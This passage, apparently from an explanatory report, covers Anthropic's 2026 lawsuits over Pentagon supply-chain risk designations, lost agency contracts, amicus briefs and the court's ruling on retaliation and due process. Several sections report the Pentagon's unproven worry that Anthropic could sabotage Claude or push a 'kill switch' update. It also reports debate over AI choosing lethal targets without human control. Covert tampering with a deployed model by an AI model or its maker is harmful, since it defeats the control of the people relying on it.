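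The answer is less clear if the company's engineers also use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software for the Army's radios. On 19 March the government told the Washington appeals court that contractors could not use Anthropic's products while working on Pentagon contracts. Five days later its lawyer agreed in San Francisco that the Section 3252 designation did not stop a contractor from using Claude Code, under a general license, to write software for a national security system. The two statements can both be correct because they concern different designations, but the engineers would have to obey the stricter designation.

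Trade associations told Lin they did not know whether the Pentagon would reject products that already contained code written by Claude. Small developers worried about free software libraries, shared collections of code that Claude might have partly written.

### Lost agencies, customers and contracts

Civilian agencies began to drop Claude on the Friday evening. The General Services Administration suspended it on USAi, its platform for offering AI models to other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked its staff's access. The director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates the big mortgage companies, announced an end to all use of Anthropic's products. Internal State Department instructions were "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

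More agencies followed over the next few days. On Saturday 28 February the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorize a Claude model. On Monday 2 March Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the Treasury was ending all use. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear warheads, issued stop-work orders to Anthropic. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March, and leaders at the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks. As the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes them, the agencies' records show officials carrying out Trump's instruction but do not show these agencies finding faults in Claude.

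More than one hundred businesses contacted Anthropic to express what it described as "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about being associated with it. A partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its non-defense work for the Food and Drug Administration. Within days, deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars had stalled, potential clients had left negotiations and some customers had terminated their contracts. Large law firms advised government contractors to audit their "Anthropic exposure" and prepare alternatives.

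Anthropic's annual recurring revenue from the public sector, the yearly value of continuing contracts, had quadrupled between December 2025 and the end of January 2026. Before the dispute, the company had expected this figure to reach several hundred million dollars in 2026 and projected that the business would be worth billions within five years. It now expected most or all of that to disappear unless a court intervened. Anthropic estimated that if all the measures stood, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It estimated the loss to its total 2026 revenue at "multiple billions of dollars".

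These figures come from Anthropic's executives, who were trying to persuade a judge that the company needed urgent help, and the largest are forecasts. The evidence of immediate damage is stronger. Agencies' messages record their decisions to drop Claude, and the government did not dispute that defense contractors had begun to reassess their use of it and that many wanted to stop. The record does not show how much of the losses each measure caused. But neither designation restricted purely commercial customers, so their fear probably came more from Hegseth's boycott and the label of national security risk than from the exclusions in his letters.

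## The lawsuits and the groups that took sides, March 2026

On Monday 9 March, five days after it received Hegseth's two letters, Anthropic sued in San Francisco over the federal ban, the contractor boycott and the Section 3252 designation. The same day it asked the Washington appeals court to review the Section 4713 designation, because Congress lets only that court hear the challenge.

The Washington filing, Anthropic's *Petition for Review* (2026), is barely two pages long. In it, the company called the designation a pretext for retaliation and argued that the Pentagon had exceeded its legal powers, skipped required steps and lacked support in its own record. The San Francisco complaint is 45 pages long and names as defendants 17 agencies, their heads and the Executive Office of the President, but not Trump.

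The split between the two courts was awkward for Anthropic because each designation kept it out of sensitive Pentagon work, and a victory in one court would leave the other designation in force. It therefore asked both courts for quick relief. In San Francisco it immediately requested a temporary restraining order, which holds things in place briefly until a judge can hear both sides properly. Lin went straight to the question of a preliminary injunction instead, to give the government time to respond. On 11 March Anthropic asked the Washington court to suspend the Section 4713 designation, which it said could cost it billions of dollars in revenue, according to Reuters' *Anthropic seeks appeals court stay of Pentagon supply-chain risk designation* (2026).

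### The five claims in San Francisco

Anthropic made five claims in its complaint:

- The government was punishing the company for its views on AI safety, in violation of the First Amendment rights to speak freely and to petition the government.
- The government had damaged its reputation, its contracts and its ability to compete for federal work without due process. Officials had given it no facts to answer and no hearing, and had made up their minds in advance.
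- Hegseth had broken the Administrative Procedure Act by misusing Section 3252, skipping the steps it requires and failing to explain himself.
- The agencies that dropped Claude on Trump's instruction had broken another part of the same act, which forbids an agency to impose a sanction that no statute authorizes.
- Trump had no power under the Constitution or any statute to order the federal ban.

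Besides Amodei's articles and interviews, Anthropic's speech claim covered its usage policy, its lobbying and what it had told the Pentagon during the contract talks. Its statements in the talks are the most debatable part of the claim, because a company that refuses a customer's terms is normally just doing business. Anthropic cited a Supreme Court decision that treated a public employees' union's bargaining with the government as speech. It also cited a 2025 ruling for Harvard University, in which a judge protected a refusal to give in on issues of public importance even though it took the form of rejecting contract terms.

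Anthropic argued that it was not an "adversary" under Section 3252 and had no ties to one. It pointed to an executive order and a regulation that apply the term to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, but Section 3252 itself does not define the word. The argument did not help Anthropic in the Washington case, because Section 4713 covers "any person".

Anthropic had a stronger argument about less intrusive measures. The Pentagon could have accepted the two limits, kept negotiating, or taken up the company's offer to help it move to another supplier at nominal cost. Hegseth mentioned none of these options in his post or letter. Anthropic had not yet seen the Michael memo, so it could not respond to the Pentagon's fuller reasoning until later in March.

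The claim against Trump's order was the most unusual. Anthropic relied on the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing the country's steel mills, holding that a president's order must rest on an act of Congress or on the Constitution. Anthropic also compared the ban to a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. But presidents ordinarily instruct federal agencies, and this order concerned what those agencies would use.

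Anthropic asked Lin to set the measures aside and to order the agencies to withdraw their instructions and tell staff and contractors to disregard them. It did not ask for damages.

Trump had also targeted Anthropic's law firm, WilmerHale, and its lawyers cited the rulings that blocked his orders against two other firms, Perkins Coie and Jenner & Block, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Taps Trump-Targeted Law Firm to Fight Blacklisting*.

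### Microsoft, the trade associations and the small developers

People who are not parties to a lawsuit can try to influence it by filing a written argument called an amicus brief. In *Order re Amicus Curiae Briefs*, Lin (2026) accepted the first five on 12 March and allowed others to file without asking permission. She set deadlines of 13 March for briefs supporting an injunction and 17 March for briefs opposing it.

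*Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) surveys nine of the San Francisco briefs. Eight backed Anthropic and one backed neither side. Law360, a legal news service, lists two more, from industry trade associations and from former national security officials. Lin later quoted a brief that called the measures "attempted corporate murder", without saying who wrote it.

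Microsoft was the only large technology company among these groups to file in its own name. Google and Amazon, which each own more than 10% of Anthropic, are not on either list. Microsoft sells cloud computing and AI products to the Pentagon, some of which include Claude. In its brief of 10 March, Microsoft (2026) asked for a pause in the Section 3252 designation for existing contracts. It did not argue that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

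Microsoft's main complaint was that the designation gave contractors no time to replace Claude. They would have to search their products for Anthropic's technology, rebuild them and perhaps renegotiate their contracts. Microsoft warned that this could hamper American troops at a critical time. Davies's memorandum of 6 March did give contractors 180 days, but the Pentagon had distributed it only the day before Microsoft filed.

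Microsoft was also worried about the precedent. It knew of only one public order under related powers, from July 2025, against the foreign software company Acronis. If a contract dispute could lead to the same treatment, every company that builds on another's technology would have to plan for the possibility of the government suddenly banning its supplier.

Microsoft agreed with Anthropic only in part on the two limits. It opposed using AI for domestic mass surveillance, and it said AI should not "start a war without human control". The second principle is much narrower than Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare, because it would allow a drone to choose and kill its own targets if people had started the war. Microsoft believed the government already shared its position, and it hoped a pause would allow the two sides to negotiate a settlement, as OpenAI had done.

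Four technology trade associations filed a joint brief: TechNet, the Software & Information Industry Association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Information Technology Industry Council. In announcing it, TechNet said the coalition represented the entire technology sector. The associations did not know how the measures affected code that Claude had already written, or whether a military supplier could keep offering Claude alongside other models to purely commercial customers. The US District Court for the Northern District of California cited both questions as evidence of the confusion the measures had caused.

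ACT | The App Association represented small software developers, although Apple reportedly provides most of its money. According to Lima-Strong and Hendrix, it argued that small businesses could not work out what the "cryptic" ban required, which would leave them dependent on whichever official interpreted it later. Its members were also more vulnerable than large firms to sudden changes in government procedures.

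All these businesses had a direct interest in stopping the measures, whatever they thought of Anthropic's policy. They were therefore well placed to describe the cost and confusion, but their support for an injunction is weak evidence that they supported the two limits.

### Employees and theologians who defended the two limits

More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic within hours of its lawsuit (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards*). They included Jeff Dean, the chief scientist of Google DeepMind. Lima-Strong and Hendrix later put the number at nearly 50. Irpan (2026) emphasized in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War* that all of them signed in a personal capacity.

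The employees endorsed both limits. They wrote that even today's best AI could not "safely or reliably" choose and kill targets by itself, and they opposed its use for domestic mass surveillance. They also argued that punishing Anthropic would discourage people in the field from openly discussing the dangers of AI and would make the United States less competitive. They said that if the Pentagon disliked the terms, it should have canceled the contract and found another supplier.

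Something similar had happened in 2018, when Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze aerial surveillance images. Fortune (2026) reported that their protests contributed to Google's decision not to renew its contract, and that Amazon and Microsoft took over the work.

The employees supported Anthropic even though OpenAI stood to gain business if the government shut Anthropic out. Google had mixed interests because it competes with Anthropic but also owns part of it. The employees also had their own interest in the dispute, because they might one day want their employers to be able to refuse a military use without fear of retaliation.

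A group of Catholic moral theologians and ethicists went furthest in defending Anthropic on moral grounds. They argued that setting clear limits on the use of a technology that can violate life, dignity and freedom is a sign of "caution, not defiance". They thought that mass surveillance by the Pentagon would clearly go too far, though they did not claim that Catholic teaching makes privacy an absolute right. They also noted that the Vatican had spoken out against autonomous weapons since at least 2013.

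The theologians and Anthropic wanted the same limit on weapons for partly different reasons. Amodei mainly objected that current models are unreliable, and the employees likewise wrote about the best systems "currently available". More reliable models would weaken that objection, but not a moral objection to letting a machine decide whom to kill.

### The case against both Anthropic and the Pentagon

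Four human rights and technology justice groups thought Anthropic's limits were far too weak. The Abolitionist Law Center (2026), Access Now, the Center for Constitutional Rights and Tech Justice Law filed on 13 March in support of neither party. Anthropic permitted the semi-autonomous use of Claude in the war with Iran, and the groups objected to that use.

The groups argued that if software proposes targets faster than people can assess them, a human may formally approve each strike without having time to judge whether it is lawful. They concluded that this use of Claude broke American and international law on protecting civilians, and they accused the Pentagon and Anthropic of "already jointly committing war crimes". In a statement about the brief, the Center for Constitutional Rights warned that Anthropic's officers and American officials could face prosecution. It also said that neither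 a technology company nor the Pentagon could define for itself what counts as lawful use of AI in targeting.

Neither Anthropic nor the government had asked Lin to rule on the conduct of the war, so she did not need to decide whether the accusation was true. But the groups exposed an assumption that Anthropic and the Pentagon shared, which was that the existing military uses of Claude were legal. The two sides disagreed about who should set limits beyond the law.

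### Free speech and the abuse of national security powers

Other supporters focused on the government's conduct. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026) filed a joint brief with the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The First Amendment Lawyers Association and Chamber of Progress also joined, and Perkins Coie represented all five. The groups called the designation a "temper tantrum" and argued that it would teach the public to keep quiet for fear of punishment.

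More ambitiously, they also argued that Anthropic's design choices for its models are themselves protected expression (Berry, Bennett and colleagues, 2026, *Anthropic v. Department of War*). On this view, forcing Anthropic to make Claude express ideas the company rejects would be "classic compelled speech".

That theory fits the facts less well than the simpler claim of retaliation. The two limits on Claude Gov existed only in the contract, so removing them would not have changed what Claude wrote. The theory would have been more relevant if the Pentagon had ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude on different principles.

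Alan Rozenshtein, a Minnesota law professor and an editor at Lawfare, argued from the statute's text and purpose. He wrote that Congress was largely concerned with enemies who work in secret, whereas Anthropic had openly stated its terms in good-faith negotiations. Anthropic similarly argued that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms.

Nearly two dozen former senior military officers and officials, including several former secretaries of the Navy and Air Force, accused the Pentagon's civilian leaders of misusing national security powers to punish a company that had displeased them. They argued that the government weakens a military "grounded in the rule of law" when it acts without a legal basis. They also expected technology companies to become less willing to work with the Pentagon, which would make it harder to give troops the best equipment. Unlike the employees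 and theologians, who had defended Anthropic's limits, the former officers based their argument on legality and military readiness, so even someone who wanted autonomous weapons could agree with it.

The Society for the Rule of Law's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War* (2026) describes another brief in the San Francisco case, which several of the society's founding members joined. They argued that judges should not defer to the Pentagon's security judgment if it was only a pretext for retaliation. This may be the brief that Law360 attributes to former senior national security officials.

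The American Federation of Government Employees, a union of federal workers, believed that the administration had repeatedly used weak national security claims to retaliate against labor unions, law firms, universities and individuals, and that Anthropic was the latest victim. The union had an interest in persuading courts to examine such claims closely.

### The briefs in Washington

Some groups addressed the Washington court in March, while it was considering Anthropic's request to suspend the Section 4713 designation. The *Brief of Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists as Amici Curiae* (2026) supported that request. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, also backed temporary relief, according to the *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026).

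Another brief came from 149 former federal and state judges, represented by the Democracy Defenders Fund. They argued that courts must decide what the law means even when the government invokes national security, according to Gibson Dunn (2026), the law firm that wrote the brief.

Another round of briefs followed in April, when the D.C. Circuit was preparing to decide the case itself. The court set a deadline of 22 April for Anthropic's supporters and 6 May for the government's. By then Lin had ruled in San Francisco, so the four trade associations could cite her decision.

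In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April, the associations explained why a Section 4713 exclusion can be hard to obey. Under the procurement regulations, it covers anything a contractor uses to perform the affected contract, not just what the contractor delivers. They warned that companies might decide selling to the government was no longer worth the risk. They also had an interest in the free speech claim, because they and their members often take part in lawsuits over age checks, social media bans and control of the algorithms that select online content. The law firm that had written Microsoft's brief represented them.

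The Freedom Economy Business Association and a group of "values-led investors" filed on 22 April. According to Chambers (2026), they argued that the Pentagon had exceeded its powers under the statute and the Constitution. Investors who choose companies partly for their principles have reason to care whether the government can punish a company for sticking to those principles.

The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation was more concerned about markets, arguing that the measures would harm taxpayers and make it harder for Anthropic to grow large enough to compete with foreign rivals. According to its law firm, BCLP, it also objected that the government's actions lacked an "intelligible principle", a phrase from the constitutional rule that Congress must give officials some guidance when it hands them power.

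Several of the San Francisco groups filed again in June, before Lin's final judgment. They included the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and its partners, as well as employees of OpenAI and Google, according to Law360's *OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud*. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced that the human rights groups again supported neither side.

### The Pentagon's supporters

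The Pentagon had much less outside support in court, and none of the groups in Lima-Strong and Hendrix's survey took its side. In Washington, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, filed a brief for the government on 23 April. O'Neill (2026) argues in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that private companies should not be able to dictate the terms of war to the government, especially if they make AI that is important to national security.

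This is a serious argument about democratic control. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law on surveillance or autonomous weapons, but the public cannot vote out the head of an AI company. Hegseth had made the same point on 27 February, writing that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The argument is strongest when the military depends on a single supplier, as it reportedly did on Claude for classified work, because that supplier can restrict what an elected government does by refusing to change its contract.

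Senior officials also backed Trump in public. When Bessent announced that the Treasury was dropping Claude, he said Americans deserved confidence that "every tool in government serves the public interest". The General Services Administration said it stood with Trump. These officials worked for Trump and were carrying out his instruction, so their statements add little independent evidence that Anthropic was dangerous.

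Many of Anthropic's supporters could accept the institute's point about democratic control and still oppose the designations, because the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. To justify a designation, the government also had to show a risk that Anthropic would tamper with its technology.

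## The hearing and the ruling on retaliation for speech

Lin heard Anthropic's request for a preliminary injunction on the afternoon of 24 March. Eric Hamilton, a deputy assistant attorney general, argued for the government, and Michael Mongan of WilmerHale argued for Anthropic. Lin had sent both sides questions in advance. In one, she asked what evidence showed that Anthropic could still access or control Claude after delivering it, according to All Rise News' *Judge seems to doubt Pentagon's attempt to 'cripple' Anthropic is legal*.

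The judge had to decide whether the government had broken the law by doing more than stopping its use of Claude, which both sides agreed the Pentagon could do. She started by setting aside the argument over the two limits. She called it a "fascinating public policy debate" and said the decision was "Secretary Hegseth's call", as quoted in Law & Crime's *'I find that pretty surprising'* (2026).

Hamilton claimed that the government has unrestricted power to choose its contractors. Lin was troubled that the measures did not seem "tailored to the stated national security concern", since the Pentagon could have protected its chain of command by dropping Claude. She mentioned the phrase "attempted corporate murder" from one of the amicus briefs. She was not sure it was murder, but she thought it looked like "an attempt to cripple Anthropic". *'Attempted corporate murder'* (Gerut, 2026) traces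 the phrase to a brief by investors and the Freedom Economy Business Association that quoted a post by Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump.

### The government's concessions

Hamilton agreed, when Lin asked, that Hegseth's contractor boycott had "absolutely no legal effect at all". He knew of no statute that would have allowed it, and he said no company would face liability for ignoring it. He also said the Pentagon did not intend to drop contractors for dealing with Anthropic outside their military work. When Lin asked why Hegseth had made the statement, Hamilton answered, "I don't know."

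Hamilton's best explanation was that the boycott sentence had to be read with the one before it, in which Hegseth ordered the designation. On that reading, Hegseth was only announcing a step that the Pentagon would take later. But he had written that the boycott was "effective immediately" and that his decision was "final". Mongan told Lin that the concession came 25 days after the post, which more than 13 million people had read, according to the financial information company S&P Global. He said an ordinary employee of a military contractor would take the words literally.

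The government still would not agree to an order barring the boycott. Lin asked what would stop the Pentagon from changing its mind about the sentence. Hamilton replied that the department was still assessing the situation and would act as needed "to mitigate the risk" from Anthropic. The concession was therefore much less useful to Anthropic, because its customers could not rely on a courtroom statement that the Pentagon might later abandon.

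Hamilton also argued that Anthropic's conduct had raised fears of a "kill switch" in a future software update. Lin wondered why someone who questioned how things worked would be suspected of building one. Hamilton said he was not aware of the Pentagon having any knowledge that Anthropic could alter Claude without the Pentagon's consent, and that an audit was under way to find out. So three weeks after Hegseth had formally designated the company, the Pentagon was still investigating whether one of the main dangers in the Michael memo existed. Hamilton's concession did not cover sabotage by Anthropic before it delivered Claude.

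### The test for retaliation

Lin ruled two days later. The First Amendment does not stop officials from arguing with their critics or choosing suppliers who agree with them, but it does stop them from using government power to punish speech they dislike. Under the test that federal courts in California apply, Anthropic had to show three things:

- It had engaged in activity that the First Amendment protects.
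- The government's response would "chill a person of ordinary firmness", meaning that it would deter an ordinary person from continuing to speak.
- The protected activity was a substantial motive for the response.

If Anthropic showed all three, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech. This step comes from *Mt. Healthy*, a 1977 Supreme Court case about a teacher who lost his job after making obscene gestures at students and contacting a radio station about a school memo. The Court did not want speaking out to protect a bad employee from dismissal, so it gave the school board a chance to show that it would have let him go anyway.

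Anthropic easily established the first two points. Amodei's January essay and his 26 February statement concerned the safe use of AI in war and surveillance, and courts give speech on such public questions the strongest protection. The government did not dispute that its measures would deter an ordinary person. Lin also cited the AI employees' warning that the measures would chill professional debate.

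Lin relied first on the two posts of 27 February as evidence of motive. In them, Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's ideology, and Hegseth dismissed its stance as "corporate virtue-signaling". Officials who punish a critic usually give a neutral reason, and the critic has to prove the real one with circumstantial evidence. Here, the posts announcing the punishment also contained the attacks. Calvert (2026), in *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, concludes that Trump and Hegseth damaged their own case, because they could have ended the contract without attacking the company's views.

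Lin also read the accusation that Anthropic had tried to "strong-arm" the military as a complaint about public pressure. She reasoned that the word could describe little else, since the private talks had been cordial and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. This is one of her weaker inferences, because Trump's complaint about the company's terms of service and Hegseth's complaint about a veto over operations are more naturally read as being about the contract.

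The Michael memo gave Lin better evidence. Michael had written that Anthropic "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon and had treated this as a reason to distrust it. He had also listed the company's hostility in the press as one of four developments that raised its risk level. Lin called these references direct evidence of motive. She slightly overstated the memo when she wrote that the risk had escalated "principally" because of the company's publicity, since that was only one of the four developments. But at this stage Anthropic only had to prove that its speech was a substantial motive, not the main one.

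### Whether refusing a contract term is speech

The government had argued in a brief of 17 March that Anthropic's terms of service had become "unacceptable to the Executive Branch" for national security reasons, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Trump Officials Fire Back at Anthropic Over AI Tool Ban* (2026). The brief said that Trump acted only when Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions, and that this refusal "is conduct, not protected speech", as quoted by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. The Justice Department warned that treating the refusal as protected speech would extend the First Amendment to every sale in which a company tells a customer something about its product.

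In *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (Dorf on Law, 2026), the law professor Michael Dorf considers this question using an invented company that sells humane animal traps to the National Park Service. The contract allows the service to use the traps only for moving animals to places where they have become scarce. The service then demands the right to use them for any lawful purpose. The company suspects that the service wants to kill wolves to benefit ranchers, so it refuses, and the government punishes it. Dorf calls this retaliation for declining to take part in something, not for speech. He compares the case to that of employers who objected on religious grounds to paying for contraception and relied mainly on a religious freedom statute instead of the right to free speech.

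Lin did not decide whether private contract talks can count as protected speech. She held that Anthropic was certainly speaking when it publicly explained the impasse and its reasons for refusing. Dorf likewise thought Anthropic could still win by showing that officials wanted to punish its other speech, and he considered the insults in the posts close to an admission that they did.

The government's argument therefore did not defeat the retaliation claim, but it made the claim depend heavily on what had caused the government to act against Anthropic. The First Amendment protected the company's public criticism but might not have protected its refusal to sign. Lin had to separate the effects of the two, although Amodei had announced and defended the refusal in the same statement.

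*The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden 2026) argues that the company probably had a further claim under *303 Creative*, the 2023 case in which the Supreme Court held that a state could not compel a website designer to create expression she disagreed with. If providing Claude on the Pentagon's terms would have been compelled expression, the First Amendment would have protected the refusal itself. This claim faces the same difficulty as the free speech groups' similar argument, because the two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had also argued that the government discriminated against it because of its viewpoint, but Lin did not rule on that argument because she had already found the retaliation claim likely to succeed.

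### Two meanings of "but for"

The government argued that the contract dispute was the "but for" cause of the measures, meaning that none of them would have happened "had Anthropic agreed" to the Pentagon's term. It pointed out that Amodei had advocated AI safety for years without any such reaction. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* reports that the government's lawyers maintained in court that the designation came from Anthropic's attempt to restrict military use of its models, not from its open opposition to the Pentagon.

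This is quite plausible as a statement of fact. Lin used Michael's "very close" email of 4 March as evidence that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage. The email also suggests that a signature might have ended the dispute despite Anthropic's public statements.

Lin held that the government had answered "the wrong question" by comparing what happened with what would have happened if Anthropic had signed. The law requires the government to show that, if Anthropic had refused just as firmly but had not criticized the Pentagon in public, it *would* have taken the same measures, not merely that it could have.

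The difference matters because one event can have several "but for" causes. Suppose a city housing office evicts a tenant who is late with the rent and has complained about the office to a newspaper. The tenant would have avoided eviction by paying on time, but also by not complaining, if the office never evicts tenants just for paying late. The late rent does not excuse the office for punishing the complaint.

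Lin was clearly right on the law, since the government's version of it would let officials punish any critic who had also annoyed them in some other way. It is harder to say what the Pentagon would have done if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin had two main reasons for thinking that it would not have gone so far.

The first was that the two limits were old. The government had vetted and praised Anthropic while the limits applied, and no one had suggested that they made the company a potential saboteur. This seriously weakens the claim that the limits themselves were dangerous. It is less helpful in showing whether the measures responded to Anthropic's speech or to its refusal, because both the public argument and the refusal were new in the months before the measures. Anthropic had nothing to refuse until the Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses" in autumn 2025.

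Her second reason was the scale of the response. A customer who cannot agree on terms normally stops buying. Trump's ban also covered agencies that had no dispute with Anthropic, and Hegseth's boycott covered private business unrelated to the military. Lin found no support in the record for the view that the impasse alone would have led to these measures.

Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February complicates that finding, and Lin did not discuss it in this part of her order. Hegseth had privately threatened roughly the measures that followed, and he had made them depend on the contract. The government could have argued that he wanted to make an example of Anthropic for refusing, to deter other suppliers from doing the same. Acting on that motive would not be retaliation for speech, though the measures might still be illegal for other reasons.

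The ultimatum does not settle the matter in the government's favor either, because the dispute had already been public for weeks and nobody knows whether Hegseth would have made the same threat to a company that had kept it private. Michael's memo also left uncertainty, since he described a risk that grew in several steps but did not specify which step made the designation necessary. The government had the burden of proof, so these uncertainties counted against it.

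Three judges of the Washington appeals court described the cause differently on 8 April, when they declined to suspend the parallel Section 4713 designation. They called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for that designation, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

### The *Pickering* argument

At the hearing, Hamilton suggested for the first time that Lin use another test, from *Pickering v. Board of Education*. In that 1968 case, a school board had fired a teacher for criticizing it in a letter to a newspaper. Courts applying *Pickering* weigh the value of the speech against the government's interest, as an employer, in running its services well. The Supreme Court later extended this approach to government contractors.

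The argument could have helped the government because it offered a defense even if speech had caused the measures. An employer may sometimes act against an employee over something they said, for example when the remark destroys the trust the job requires. The Pentagon could have argued that it needs the same freedom with a supplier whose technology it cannot fully inspect.

Lin held in a footnote that the government had raised *Pickering* too late to rely on it, since neither side had addressed it in its briefs. She added that the result would be the same anyway, because the government has to identify a legitimate interest that outweighs the speech and had not argued that it had one. This was enough for a ruling made in two days, but it left a serious argument largely untested, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California returned to it in its August judgment. *Pickering*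 would most help the government defend the Pentagon's own choice of suppliers. It is much harder to apply to the boycott, which was an attempt to control how private companies spent their own money.

### The unions' case against Trump

The precedent most dangerous to Anthropic came from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviews Lin's decisions. On 26 February, the day before the two posts, the court had ruled for Trump in another retaliation case. The lead plaintiff was the American Federation of Government Employees, which later filed a brief in support of Anthropic.

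In March 2025 Trump had issued an order removing collective bargaining rights from workers at many federal agencies, under a statute that lets a president do this where bargaining is incompatible with national security. Six unions representing about 800,000 federal employees sued, arguing that he was punishing them for their lawsuits and public criticism. They relied heavily on a White House fact sheet in which the administration complained that certain unions had "declared war on President Trump's agenda". A district judge in San Francisco blocked the order.

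The Ninth Circuit lifted that injunction in *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026). The judges assumed that the unions had met the first three parts of the test, but found that Trump would have issued the order anyway. The order contained no hostile language. Parts of the fact sheet did, but the judges found that, as a whole, it mainly explained how bargaining interfered with security work. They gave the president some deference on national security and did not think the law required them to read his staff's words "in the worst possible light".

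Lin distinguished the case in another footnote. The unions could point only to stray remarks in a document that accompanied a neutral order, whereas Trump and Hegseth had expressed their hostility in the measures themselves. The order against the unions also had a legitimate national security basis, but Lin found that the government had identified none for its sweeping prohibitions on Anthropic.

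That distinction applies most clearly to the contractor boycott. Hegseth announced it in a post full of complaints about Anthropic's rhetoric, and the government's own lawyer could not explain why. Because no one was going to enforce the boycott, it could not have protected any military system, but it could frighten customers. The federal ban is a somewhat closer case, because presidents have wide control over what agencies use. But Trump's language was openly political, and he gave no security reason for keeping Claude out of agencies that handle nothing secret.

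The distinction is weakest for the Section 3252 designation. Hegseth's letter was as neutral in tone as Trump's order against the unions. The complaints about the press were in the supporting memo, which also contained several pages of technical concerns. A court that followed the Ninth Circuit's approach could therefore read the memo as a whole and find that it was mainly about security. Still, Michael had made the criticism part of his case for the designation. The statute in the unions' case allowed Trump to consider whether bargaining was compatible with national security, whereas Section 3252 concerns sabotage, and a company's complaints to newspapers are poor evidence that it plans sabotage.

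A procedural difference also favored Anthropic. The district judge in the unions' case had apparently never considered whether Trump would have acted without their speech. Lin did, and Judge John Owens of the Ninth Circuit described that question in a separate opinion as purely one of fact. Appeals judges are usually reluctant to overrule a trial judge's findings of fact. But Owens also warned that rulings on preliminary injunctions may be a poor guide to the final result, because the evidence can change as a case develops.

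## The ruling on due process and the supply chain statute

Besides retaliation, which depended on the government's motives, Lin gave two grounds for the injunction that depended more on how the government had acted. She found that it had probably denied Anthropic due process, and that Hegseth had probably broken the rules Congress set for supply chain designations. The due process finding covered all three measures, so it could support the injunction even if a higher court disagreed with her about the government's motives.

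### A damaging label combined with exclusion

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking life, liberty or property without due process. No company has a right to a government contract, so Anthropic first had to show that it had lost something the amendment protects. It argued that it had lost both liberty and property, and Lin needed only the liberty claim. Liberty here includes the freedom to pursue a chosen line of work without unreasonable government interference.

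The government must offer a hearing when it both insults someone and concretely changes their position, a test known as "reputation plus". An insult alone does not usually deprive anyone of liberty, even if it ruins their reputation. Lin compared Anthropic with Old Dominion, a dairy company in a 1980 case. A government agent had decided that the company "lacked integrity", which shut it out of future government work and threatened its survival. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that the company had lost a protected liberty.

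The government replied that Anthropic could carry on its trade because it still had its private customers. Lin held that even a partial loss is enough if a broad exclusion seriously damages a company's ability to win contracts in its field. She called Trump's order a permanent debarment and found that Hegseth's boycott and the Section 3252 designation also combined a damaging accusation with an immediate loss of business.

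The designation is the hardest of the three measures to fit into this test. It carried the worst label, but it excluded Anthropic only from national security systems, and Lin mostly described the measures' combined damage. In an analysis published by Chambers (2026), the law firm Fluet writes that Lin adopted the firm's view that the designation was effectively debarment. But in the passage Fluet cites, she used the word "debarment" for Trump's order.

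### Whether a hearing afterward was enough

Courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits, to decide how much procedure the government owes. They weigh the importance of what the person stands to lose against the government's interests, including the burden of extra procedure. They also consider how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake and how much another safeguard would help.

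Anthropic's interest in its reputation and the government's interest in national security were both strong, so the due process question depended largely on the risk of a mistake. Anthropic knew that the Pentagon disliked its contract terms, but it didn't learn that the Pentagon suspected it might commit sabotage in the future, or why, until the government filed the Michael memo in court. Ramasamy, the head of Anthropic's public-sector business, then testified that the memo contained basic misunderstandings of how Claude works, which the company could have corrected if anyone had asked.

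Michael answered in his second declaration that the Pentagon "need not share its national security concerns with private actors". *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*, a detailed commentary on the website LessWrong that openly sides with Anthropic, quotes the declaration. Michael also testified that the Pentagon would consider any information from Anthropic that might justify changing the designation.

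That offer supported the government's main argument, that a hearing afterward can satisfy the Constitution when officials must act quickly. Courts accept this in real emergencies. For example, if the Treasury warned a suspected terrorist group before freezing its bank account, the group would move the money before the hearing.

Lin found no such emergency. The Pentagon had worked with Anthropic for more than a year under the terms it now objected to, and it planned to take six months to remove Claude. She saw no sign that the danger had grown by 27 February or 3 March, and the only urgency came from the deadline Hegseth had set.

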